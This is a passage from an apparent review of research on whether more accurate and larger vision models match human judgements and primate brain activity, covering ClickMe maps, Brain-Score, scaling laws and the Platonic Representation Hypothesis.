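Fel and colleagues compared 84 models with the ClickMe maps. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched them best, at 38%. Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, had 22% agreement, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. All these agreement scores are low. As a baseline, they scored a single map, the average of all human maps, which mostly marks the middle of the picture, and only half of the models beat it.

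They found the same decline with 200 Clicktionary pictures, then tested whether people and networks use the marked parts in the same way. They showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to see each picture and answer whether it showed an animal. They then measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important parts became visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to match people less well.

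The BagNet matched people best in this experiment, which is a reason for caution, because BagNets can't use the way an object's parts fit together. Fel and colleagues limited the viewing time to study the first rapid stage of vision, and a network may match people at that stage but lack much of what they do with more time.

### Neurons in the monkey brain

The second line of evidence comes from the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that is important for recognising objects. In the early 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons there respond to pictures. Many neuroscientists therefore hoped that progress in computer vision would also explain biological vision.

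The standard test comes from Brain-Score, a public benchmark. Researchers fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network. They test the formula on pictures left out of the fitting and report the result for the best layer. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 135 models and recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys fixated on many points in each picture, so the recordings also show which parts of the picture made the neurons respond.

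The most accurate models were worse at predicting the neurons, and three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score showed the same decline. Newer designs, more training data, training without labels and training against adversarial attacks did not prevent the decline. The accurate models' predictions depended too much on the background. The sample was small, with 95 recording channels and 14 pictures per monkey. The neurons also came from areas that respond strongly to faces, which aren't an ImageNet category. The Brain-Score recordings don't share this focus on faces, which makes them important here.

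### The turning point

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) brought these results together in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. On Brain-Score, models predicted the neurons' responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variance. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse.

They also tested several hundred models from a public library on a version of ImageNet that accepts more than one correct label per picture. The human scores came from five people. Of the models, 111 (30%) performed within the human range and 4 (1%) did better than people. All four belong to the EVA family of vision transformers. One of them, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the responses of inferotemporal neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

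Agreement with the ClickMe maps followed the same pattern. It peaked with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and dropped steeply among more accurate models. Fel and colleagues' comparison had also included models trained for robustness, but DenseNet121 agreed best with the human maps. Which model agrees best therefore seems to depend on the selection of models and the details of the method, more than the general decline does.

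Linsley and colleagues split the models at the turning point and ran analyses of variance, which estimate how much of the variation in the models' scores is associated with each of their properties.

| Agreement with | Models before the turning point | Models after it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Rose with ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data | No link to the number of parameters or layers, the variety of data or the type of network |
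| ClickMe maps | Depended on training data and training method | These links disappeared |

They conclude that the methods behind today's accuracy are unrelated to those that shape primate vision. The analyses give less support to the claim that scale causes the decline. If larger size or more data made models worse, the larger and more heavily trained models after the turning point should score lower, but no such link appeared. The evidence better fits the view that scale stopped helping and something else, still unidentified, lowered the scores. However, the models after the turning point have similar accuracies, which makes any remaining effect harder to detect.

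### Writing the maps into the objective

The ClickMe maps can also serve as training data. In 2018, Linsley and colleagues added a module to ResNet-50 that strengthens some regions of the picture and weakens others, and trained the module to match the human maps. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 46.1% to 50.7%. The maps didn't help when the researchers used them to train a ResNet-50 without the module.

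Fel and colleagues then found a method that needs no extra module, which they call harmonisation. Let $g$ be the network's gradient map for a picture, $h$ the human map and $\theta_k$ the network's parameters. The objective is to minimise

$$-\log p_y \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(h))^{+}\big\rVert \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_k \theta_k^2 .$$

The first term is cross-entropy, and the last penalises large parameters. The middle term penalises differences between the two maps. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ resolutions, so the network must match both the general region and the finer detail. Because clicks and gradients have different units, $z$ shifts and rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plus sign turns negative values into 0, leaving only regions of above-average importance. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the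 strength of the two penalties.

A picture might have four regions (a dog's face, its body, some grass and a watermark) and a human map of (60, 20, 0, 0). After rescaling and removing negative values, the map becomes (1.63, 0, 0, 0). A network with gradients (6, 2, 0, 0) has the same values after these steps, so its penalty at this resolution is zero. A network that relies on the watermark, with gradients (0, 0, 2, 6), has (0, 0, 0, 1.63) and a penalty of 2.31. Both networks may classify the picture correctly, and cross-entropy alone would not distinguish them.

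Fel and colleagues trained four networks in this way on all of ImageNet, leaving out the middle term for pictures without a human map. A vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, measured on pictures it had not trained on, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 showed similar gains. EfficientNet-B0 also agreed much better with the human maps, but its accuracy hardly changed. Adding human maps to the objective therefore didn't reduce accuracy. How much the maps added to the transformer's accuracy is less certain, because Fel and colleagues report testing their training recipe without the maps only on VGG16 and ResNet-50.

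Training networks on the maps would be expected to improve their agreement with them, and a network might learn to produce human-looking gradients while still using the background. But the harmonised networks, especially the transformer, also came closer to people in the half-second animal test, which wasn't part of the training. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonisation also made networks' sensitivity to adversarial attacks more human-like.

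In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues harmonised six networks, which predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 ordinary models. The harmonised networks still explained only 50% to 60% of the variance. The result is impressive because the networks were trained without neural data. But ClickMe players mostly mark the faces of animals, and the recordings came from face-selective areas, so part of the gain may come from training the networks to attend to faces. Tests on neurons from other areas would show how much.

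### Is scale to blame?

These comparisons again all use ready-made models that differ in several ways at once. The models in the 2025 comparison had also all finished their training on ImageNet, so even those first trained on larger, more varied datasets could have picked up ImageNet's shortcuts at that stage. Fel and colleagues suggest that recent gains in accuracy may partly come from such shortcuts. Controlled training is a better test of scale, and in those experiments the fit to neurons levels off, as the next section describes.

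The method of fitting the trend also makes the decline look more inevitable than it is. Linsley and colleagues fit their trend lines to models on the Pareto frontier, those that no other model beats on both accuracy and agreement. Past the model with the highest agreement, such a line always slopes down, unless that model is also the most accurate. The size of the drop and the number of models that follow the trend therefore matter more than the direction of the slope. Agreement falls considerably, from 38% for DenseNet121 to 22% for ConvNeXt, but the line would slope down even if the difference were much smaller.

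The gradient maps are another possible source of error. They are often speckled, while human maps are smooth, so accurate models might score badly merely because their maps are noisier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this by shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which averages out fine speckle, and the decline remained. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't address regions that matter despite having low gradients. A better check would use a second method that hides parts of the picture and measures the effect on the answer. Colin and colleagues made a check of this sort in their 2026 study of how well people understand visual features. Treating the maps as only a stand-in for what a model uses, they scored people's clicks again with a different type of map and found broadly the same order of models. This is reassuring about maps of single features, but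 the ClickMe comparison needs its own check.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), by contrast, reports that language and vision models that perform better on standard benchmarks also agree better with brains, and interprets this as a form of convergent evolution. The two findings may be compatible, because a correlation across models of very different ability can be strongly positive even if agreement falls among the best few.

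It is also unclear how far agreement on image regions indicates human-likeness in general. In the learning tasks of Demircan and colleagues, where CLIP models predicted people's choices best, a model's fit to those choices correlated with its ClickMe score at −0.48, so models that relied more on the same regions as people tended to predict the choices less well. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching them on the meaning of whole objects. Scale could also produce the correlation without this conflict, because the larger models in their study predicted learning better and highly accurate models tend to match the ClickMe maps less well. Harmonised models were among the adjusted models that brought no consistent gain in that study, although their representations made the tasks easier to learn on average.

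Other comparisons give similarly mixed results. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared Brain-Score's measures, odd-one-out judgements and the similarity of attention maps across 42 models. Similar measures tended to agree, except for odd-one-out judgements, and the estimates were rather uncertain. In Colin and colleagues' six transformers, overlap with the regions people attend to barely correlated (0.14) with how well people could locate the models' features, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

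Serre's group doesn't see human maps as the final answer. Linsley and Serre (2023) argued in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that networks need better data and learning algorithms. Linsley and colleagues (2025) propose training networks in moving, realistic scenes that resemble what a developing animal sees, going further than Lu and colleagues' blurred and faded photographs. They also argue that this will take far more computation than earlier attempts. The group thus expects scale to help again once the training data and the objective are closer to those of biological vision, but nobody has yet tested this at the scale it proposes.

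## Six hundred models trained to measure the effect of scale

Ready-made models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference makes one more human-like than another. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 models from scratch, varying the numbers of parameters and training pictures separately. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. As the models grew and saw more pictures, their mistakes became steadily more like those of primates. The models' agreement with neurons levelled off, whereas it had fallen among the ready-made models in the previous section.

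### One factor at a time

The models came from six families. Four were convolutional networks: AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, a newer design with fewer built-in assumptions than the others. The fifth was CORnet-S, the brain-inspired network with feedback connections, and the sixth was the vision transformer. Most families came in several standard sizes. Gokce and Schrimpf also built 33 variants of a small ResNet, changing either the width of its layers, from a sixteenth to four times the usual, or the number of layers.

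These models were trained on all of ImageNet or ecoset, or on a random subset with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 pictures per class. The smallest ImageNet subset had 1,000 pictures, and the full set had almost 1.3 million. The objective was ordinary cross-entropy, and most models made 100 passes through their pictures. With the number of passes fixed, a model with more pictures also trained for longer, so the measured benefit of more data includes the benefit of extra training.

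Gokce and Schrimpf then ran five tests from Brain-Score on each model. Four compare the model with recordings from monkeys, in areas that run from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The V1 and V2 tests use 315 pictures of textures and about a hundred neurons each. The V4 and IT tests use 2,560 pictures, with 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. For every area, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the usual linear formula on 90% of the pictures. The score is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the real responses on the remaining 10%.

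The fifth test compares the models' behaviour with that of primates. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a simple classifier to each model's representations, using 2,160 labelled pictures, and recorded how it confused objects in 240 others. The score is the correlation between these confusions and those of primates. Unlike error consistency, it takes into account which objects a model confuses. If primates tend to confuse dogs with wolves, a model that does the same scores higher than one that confuses dogs with teapots. All five scores are fractions of the highest score that the noise in the data allows.

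### The power law

To describe how the scores change with scale, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a power law, a type of curve that machine learning researchers often use to predict how much a larger model will improve:

$$1 - S = E + A\,X^{-\alpha} .$$

$S$ is the agreement score, so $1-S$ is the distance from perfect agreement. $X$ is the amount of scale, which can be parameters, pictures processed or computation. The distance is the sum of $E$, which remains however large $X$ becomes, and $A\,X^{-\alpha}$, which shrinks as $X$ grows. Every tenfold increase in $X$ multiplies the shrinking part by $10^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes it shrink faster.

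For computation $C$, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neurons}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} .$$

The behavioural curve has an $E$ of zero, so it tends to 1. The neural curve has an $E$ of 0.52 and can never rise above 0.48. Ten times the computation removes 31% of the distance to the neural limit but only 13% of the distance to perfect behaviour. Agreement with neurons therefore improves quickly and soon has almost nothing left to gain, as the values of the two formulas show:

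| Training computation (operations) | Behaviour | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 10<sup>32</sup> | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Training a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the largest models in the study perhaps took a hundred times as many. The last three rows are extrapolations far beyond the models that produced the curves.

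Gokce and Schrimpf found the same pattern when they changed the training objective. With more computation, ResNets trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, kept getting closer to primate behaviour, but their match to neural responses levelled off. The same was true of 94 pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which had learned from much larger and more varied datasets.

### What "tends to 1" costs

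Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up current designs and collections might be enough to match human behaviour in object recognition. The formula gives an idea of the price. For a score of 0.9, the term $1.4\,C^{-0.06}$ has to fall to 0.1, so $C^{0.06}$ must be 14:

$$C = 14^{1/0.06} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ units} \approx 10^{32} \text{ operations}.$$

A million chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need about 4,000 years for this. Halving the distance again, to reach 0.95, would multiply the computation by another $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000.

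The figure of 10<sup>32</sup> is very uncertain. An exponent printed as 0.06 could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065. At 0.055, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, which would take the million chips 220,000 years. At 0.065, it gives about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take them 140 years.

It is also doubtful that the curve tends to 1. A different curve, $0.8 - 1.3\,C^{-0.085}$, can never exceed 0.8, yet it stays within about 0.013 of the published one between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Models trained in that range could show which curve is right only if their scores followed it very closely. But a score of 0.9 is possible only on the published curve, and even there it takes a great deal of compute. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their functions may not hold beyond the scales they tested. They found that agreement with primate behaviour was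 still rising at the largest of those scales, which does not establish that scale will eventually close the gap.

### More pictures, more parameters or a better start

To separate the two kinds of scale, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula with one term for the number of parameters $N$ and another for the number of pictures processed $D$:

$$1 - S = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

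The parameter term shrinks quickly, so enlarging a model soon brings little improvement. The data term shrinks more slowly, so adding pictures keeps helping for longer. From this they calculated that, for a computation budget $C$, the best number of pictures grows as $C^{0.7}$ and the best number of parameters as $C^{0.3}$. Ten times the computation therefore calls for five times as many pictures but only twice as many parameters.

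Adding parameters while training on all the available pictures leads to a predicted limit of 0.44. Adding pictures leads to an only slightly higher limit, 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with ecoset. Neither approach gets far past the plateau.

The content of the training pictures also matters. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small ResNet on about 11 million pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, and its score was close to the curves for ImageNet and ecoset. Training on 1.8 million pictures of places gave scores below those curves. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits had hardly any effect, although that collection is nearly as large as ImageNet.

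The networks' architecture mattered most when there were few training images. ResNets and EfficientNets, which apply the same small filters all over an image, predicted neurons' responses fairly well before any training at all. CORnet-S also did well with few images. Transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed far more data before their scores began to rise. With enough data, all the families scored about the same.

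This resembles the history Sutton tells in *The Bitter Lesson*, where built-in knowledge helps at first and then stops mattering. But he expects the general method to keep improving after it catches up, and here all the families stopped at the same plateau. The built-in knowledge also concerned how a visual system is wired. None of the networks learned from human judgements of what is alike, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such judgements would lose their value in the same way.

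Untrained networks hardly agreed with primate behaviour, so agreement on mistakes has to be learned. Some of the neural score, however, comes from the architecture alone. The benefit of scale grew along the ventral stream, from smallest in V1 to larger in V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour.

### Confusing two objects and grouping them

In the odd-one-out study, larger ImageNet models matched people's choices no better than smaller ones did, whereas here the match to behaviour improved steadily with scale. Both results can hold because the two tests measure different things. Primates mostly confuse objects that look alike. Someone may take a blurred dog for a wolf but is unlikely to take a ball for a racket. Given a ball, a racket and a teapot, though, the same person will put the ball with the racket, because people use them together. A network can learn which classes are easy to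 confuse without learning how people relate things of all kinds, and the THINGS triplets require that broader knowledge.

The behavioural score also depends on whether a model can recognise objects, and it rose in step with accuracy on new ImageNet and ecoset pictures. Many of the 600 models had seen only a few pictures per class, so part of the curve reflects the difference between networks that can't recognise objects and networks that can. The ImageNet models in the odd-one-out comparison were all competent classifiers already, so they could not improve in this way.

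Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s showed that even agreement on mistakes doesn't always improve with more data. Their most accurate models were better than people on many of the altered pictures, and a model that rarely fails where people do will not share many of their mistakes. Accuracy and agreement can more easily rise together on a test where models are still less accurate than primates.

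### DINOv3 and the human brain

Gokce and Schrimpf's neural recordings came from monkeys, and most of their models learned from labels. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with human brains and DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns without labels. They trained eight versions from scratch, which differed in size, amount of training or type of picture.

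The brain data came from eight people who had each looked at 10,000 scenes while a scanner measured blood flow (fMRI), which shows where the brain is active. Four others had looked at 22,500 THINGS pictures while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields (MEG), which show when the brain is active. Raugel and colleagues again fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from a model's responses. The model's score was the correlation between those predictions and new brain responses.

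Four sizes of DINOv3, all trained on the same 1.7 billion pictures, gave these fMRI scores:

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores are low because they average over thousands of points in the brain, many of which have little to do with vision. At the best point, the largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion parameters, reached 0.45. Raugel and colleagues stress that larger models scored consistently higher, and the differences are statistically reliable. But each step in the table multiplies the parameters by about four, and the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. This looks much like the approach to a plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf describe. The table leaves out the seven-billion-parameter model. In a separate analysis its average score was 0.09, lower than that of the smallest model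 in the table, so either the two analyses aren't comparable or the trend doesn't continue.

Larger models also have more numbers in their representations, which gives a linear formula more inputs to use. This has complicated research on language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scan studies and cites three in which larger language models matched brain activity better. But in another study, which compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. DINOv3's scores do depend on learning, since the average for the seven-billion model was only 0.03 before training. It is less clear whether the small differences between sizes would remain under the same control.

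Agreement with V1 and V2 came early in training, and agreement with areas in the prefrontal cortex came much later. Across 15 areas, models tended to take longer to reach half their final score for areas farther from V1 (a correlation of 0.91) and for areas that grow more between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Model size also made the most difference in the higher areas, as in the monkey data.

Their most informative experiment on priors varied the type of picture used in training. Three copies of a 300-million-parameter model were each trained on 10 million pictures: one on everyday photographs from Instagram, street views and ImageNet, one on satellite pictures, and one on pictures of cells under a microscope. All three came to resemble the brain more as they trained, but the copy trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even in V1. Since the copies had the same design, objective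 and number of pictures, the difference must come from the content. People choose what to photograph and point the camera from human height, so a large collection of everyday photographs contains much information about human visual experience. A model that becomes more brain-like by training on such a collection hasn't done so through scale alone.

### Where the plateau comes from

A plateau may reflect a limit of the models or of the test. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the first study to eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people, made with implanted electrodes, fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrodes on the scalp). Agreement with the brain levelled off in all eight, and adding parameters stopped helping sooner than adding data or computation. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP had similar scores despite large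 differences in size and training data.

The height of the plateau varied between sets of recordings, however, and depended on how many recordings were available for fitting the linear formula. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the formula to more pairs of pictures and brain responses, the score rose steadily, and by more than it did with any change they made to the networks. For four of the eight sets, the fitted curve tends to 1, though this is an extrapolation, like the one for behaviour. On a monkey dataset with more than 22,000 pictures, the average score reached 0.80, or 0.85 with a more flexible formula.

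The 2025 study fitted each formula for V4 and IT using about 2,300 pictures. With more pictures, the limit of 0.48 would therefore probably have been higher, so it isn't a fixed property of current vision models. Avitan and Golan's results on the odd-one-out test also suggest this, since several models came close to the human limit once there were enough judgements for the probe. But the additional agreement comes from the brain recordings used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces a more brain-like network.

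*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) raises doubts about the measure itself. It reports that very different vision models score about equally on human fMRI recordings. With a linear formula, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Once models score this high, the test can't measure further progress.

The effect of scale also depends on which layer is compared. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) examines the reverse task, working out from brain activity which picture a person was looking at. It found that larger vision models had no advantage when the comparison used their final layer, but a clear one when it used a middle layer. The final layers of large models may be too abstract to match the brain signals. Gokce and Schrimpf had chosen a suitable layer for each brain area, so this can't explain their plateau, but it may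 explain why some other studies found no benefit from size.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the most awkward result for rankings based on neurons. A network's parameters can change without changing its answers, as in the rescaling example at the start. The experiment changed networks in this way to raise or lower their scores on the IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf also used. One of them was the leading model on Brain-Score's neural ranking, a transformer with 86 million parameters. A network's IT score could change as much as it would from switching to another design, while its agreement with V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed. Networks that give the same answers can therefore differ considerably in how well they match IT, so a small difference between models on this test is weak evidence about their size or training.

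Gokce and colleagues also tried writing brain data into the training objective. They continued training already trained networks on a weighted sum of ImageNet cross-entropy and the squared error in predicting brain responses. They kept the linear formulas fixed, so only the network could change. A small transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A larger transformer's score rose from 0.539 to 0.547. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt gained little or nothing.

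These gains are tiny, but a network trained on one set of recordings usually predicted the others better as well, including those made with a different technique. The gains also grew with the number of recordings and showed no sign of levelling off. Training on brain recordings reduced accuracy, whereas adding human maps to the objective in the ClickMe experiments left it unchanged or improved it. Brain recordings are noisier and much harder to collect than clicks on a picture, which may be one reason they have helped less so far.

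## Do capable models converge on one representation?

Gokce and colleagues found that DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP matched brain recordings about equally well, although the models differ in size, objective and training pictures. Perhaps such models have come to represent the world in much the same way. Without a premise of this kind, *The Bitter Lesson* implies nothing about human-like vision. The best-known argument for one is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

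The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. It holds that photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and that a sufficiently capable model recovers the structure of whatever casts them.

### Why larger models might become alike

The first reason Huh and colleagues give is that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell airplanes from dogs can rely on blue sky. If it must also tell dogs from wolves, judge distances and outline objects, far fewer representations will work. Second, small networks may be unable to compute the best representation and so approximate it in different ways, while large ones can compute it and therefore converge on it. Third, although a large network could fit its data in countless complicated ways, training tends to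 favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

The first reason supports broader training as much as larger models. ImageNet classification is a single task, so it should constrain a representation only weakly. This fits the finding that larger ImageNet models matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than smaller ones. The second reason requires a single best representation, but many representations do equally well on cross-entropy, as the rescaling example at the start showed. A preference for simplicity would have to narrow these down to one. Huh and colleagues think scale is sufficient for convergence, but that some methods reach it much more efficiently than others.

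### A world of things that occur together

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or come from random moments. The best answer depends on how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

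$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

Suppose a dog is present at 10% of moments and a leash at 5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together at 0.5% of moments. If they actually occur together at 4%, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or 2.1. If a dog and a teapot occur together half as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 0.5, or −0.7.

If the learner scores each pair by the dot product of its two representations, its loss is lowest when $f(a)\cdot f(b) = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c$ for some constant $c$. Two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, because each event has one picture and one caption. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions will therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

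Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no caption contains everything in a photograph of a solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how closely their models can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models.

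Even in the idealised world, the models converge on a record of what occurs together, which may differ from what people find alike. Dogs appear with leashes far more often than with wolves, so the dog's dot product would be higher with the leash than with the wolf. A person shown all three would probably pick the leash as the odd one out. Occurring together is a better guide to likeness for colours. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often colours occur together in pictures and others from language models, and all resembled the layout of human colour perception. This may be because neighbouring points in a picture often differ only slightly in shade, so colours that occur together also tend to look alike.

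### The same neighbours in pictures and captions

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item $i$, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours according to model A and according to model B, and counts how many appear in both sets. With $n$ items, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k} .$$

Suppose a language model reads four captions and a vision model sees the four matching pictures, and we look only at each item's single nearest neighbour:

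| Item | Nearest by caption | Nearest by picture | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Wolf | Yes |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Teapot | Cup | Dog | No |
| Cup | Teapot | Dog | No |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Neighbours chosen at random would agree a third of the time, since each item has three possible neighbours. With $k=3$, each model's set would contain all the other items, so the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned.

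Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that the models that could solve more tasks from a standard benchmark shared more nearest neighbours with each other. They also gave Wikipedia captions to language models trained only on text, gave the matching pictures to vision models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relation was nearly linear.

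But the highest score was only about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 pairs, chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. CLIP, which learns from captions, matched the language models better than other vision models did, but further training with an ordinary classification objective, on ImageNet labels, reduced that agreement.

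### Similarity by chance

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* prompted many studies, and in 2026 several groups asked how much of the measured convergence was real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can score higher on convergence without having learned more in common.

The width of a model's representations, meaning how many numbers each one contains, can inflate similarity scores. This particularly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two complete tables of similarities, much as RSA does. When a representation contains far more numbers than there are pictures, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another. Two unrelated models then produce nearly the same table, with high values where a picture is compared with itself and values near zero elsewhere, which raises their CKA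 score. For random vectors with $d$ numbers each and $n$ pictures, the expected score is about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 pictures, it is 0.16 for 200 numbers and 0.89 for 8,192. The effect is smaller for real representations because they are less evenly spread than random vectors. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

Depth can also raise similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384 chances for a high score, and deeper models give more.

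The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose handles both problems:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the real score together with the 200 shuffled ones and take the 191st of the 201, counting from the lowest, as the threshold $c$. About 95% of the scores are no higher than this.
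5. If the real score $s$ is above $c$, report $(s-c)/(1-c)$. Otherwise report 0.

A small model with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 has a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. A large model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 also has a corrected score of 0.20. After correction, the large model no longer appears to agree better than the small one.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures of global structure also lost their trends, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore narrow the hypothesis to shared local neighbourhoods and call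 their version Aristotelian, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement, since complete agreement on global structure would imply agreement on neighbourhoods.

This matters for the comparison with people because, according to AligNet, the project that trained vision models on human judgements, ordinary vision models also fail to capture how broad kinds of things relate to one another.

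### How local is a neighbourhood?

In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are not very similar to it. If the set contains only a few animals, a dog's neighbours will include most of them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and a language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the two kinds of model can find sensible but different neighbours. For example, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car.

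A larger collection makes the test stricter, but that alone can't explain the fall in agreement between pictures and captions, because two vision models kept most of their agreement when the collection grew in the same way. Agreement between pictures and captions also held up when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that the gain in agreement from stronger language models levelled off in recent models and was much weaker with a million pairs than with 1,024. Much of what Gröger and colleagues call local structure may therefore be agreement about broad kinds rather than finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

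*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated which items belong together from how far apart they are, two questions that earlier comparisons had mixed. It used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. Larger models agreed better on both neighbours and these links, even after the correction for chance.

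You and colleagues then counted a shared link fully only if both models gave it the same length. Its weight was

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two lengths after rescaling and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$. Average agreement on neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings, and agreement on the tree fell slightly further each time. Some fall is inevitable, because the formula can only lower the score. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter. Scale therefore seems to improve agreement on which things belong together more reliably than agreement on how alike they are.

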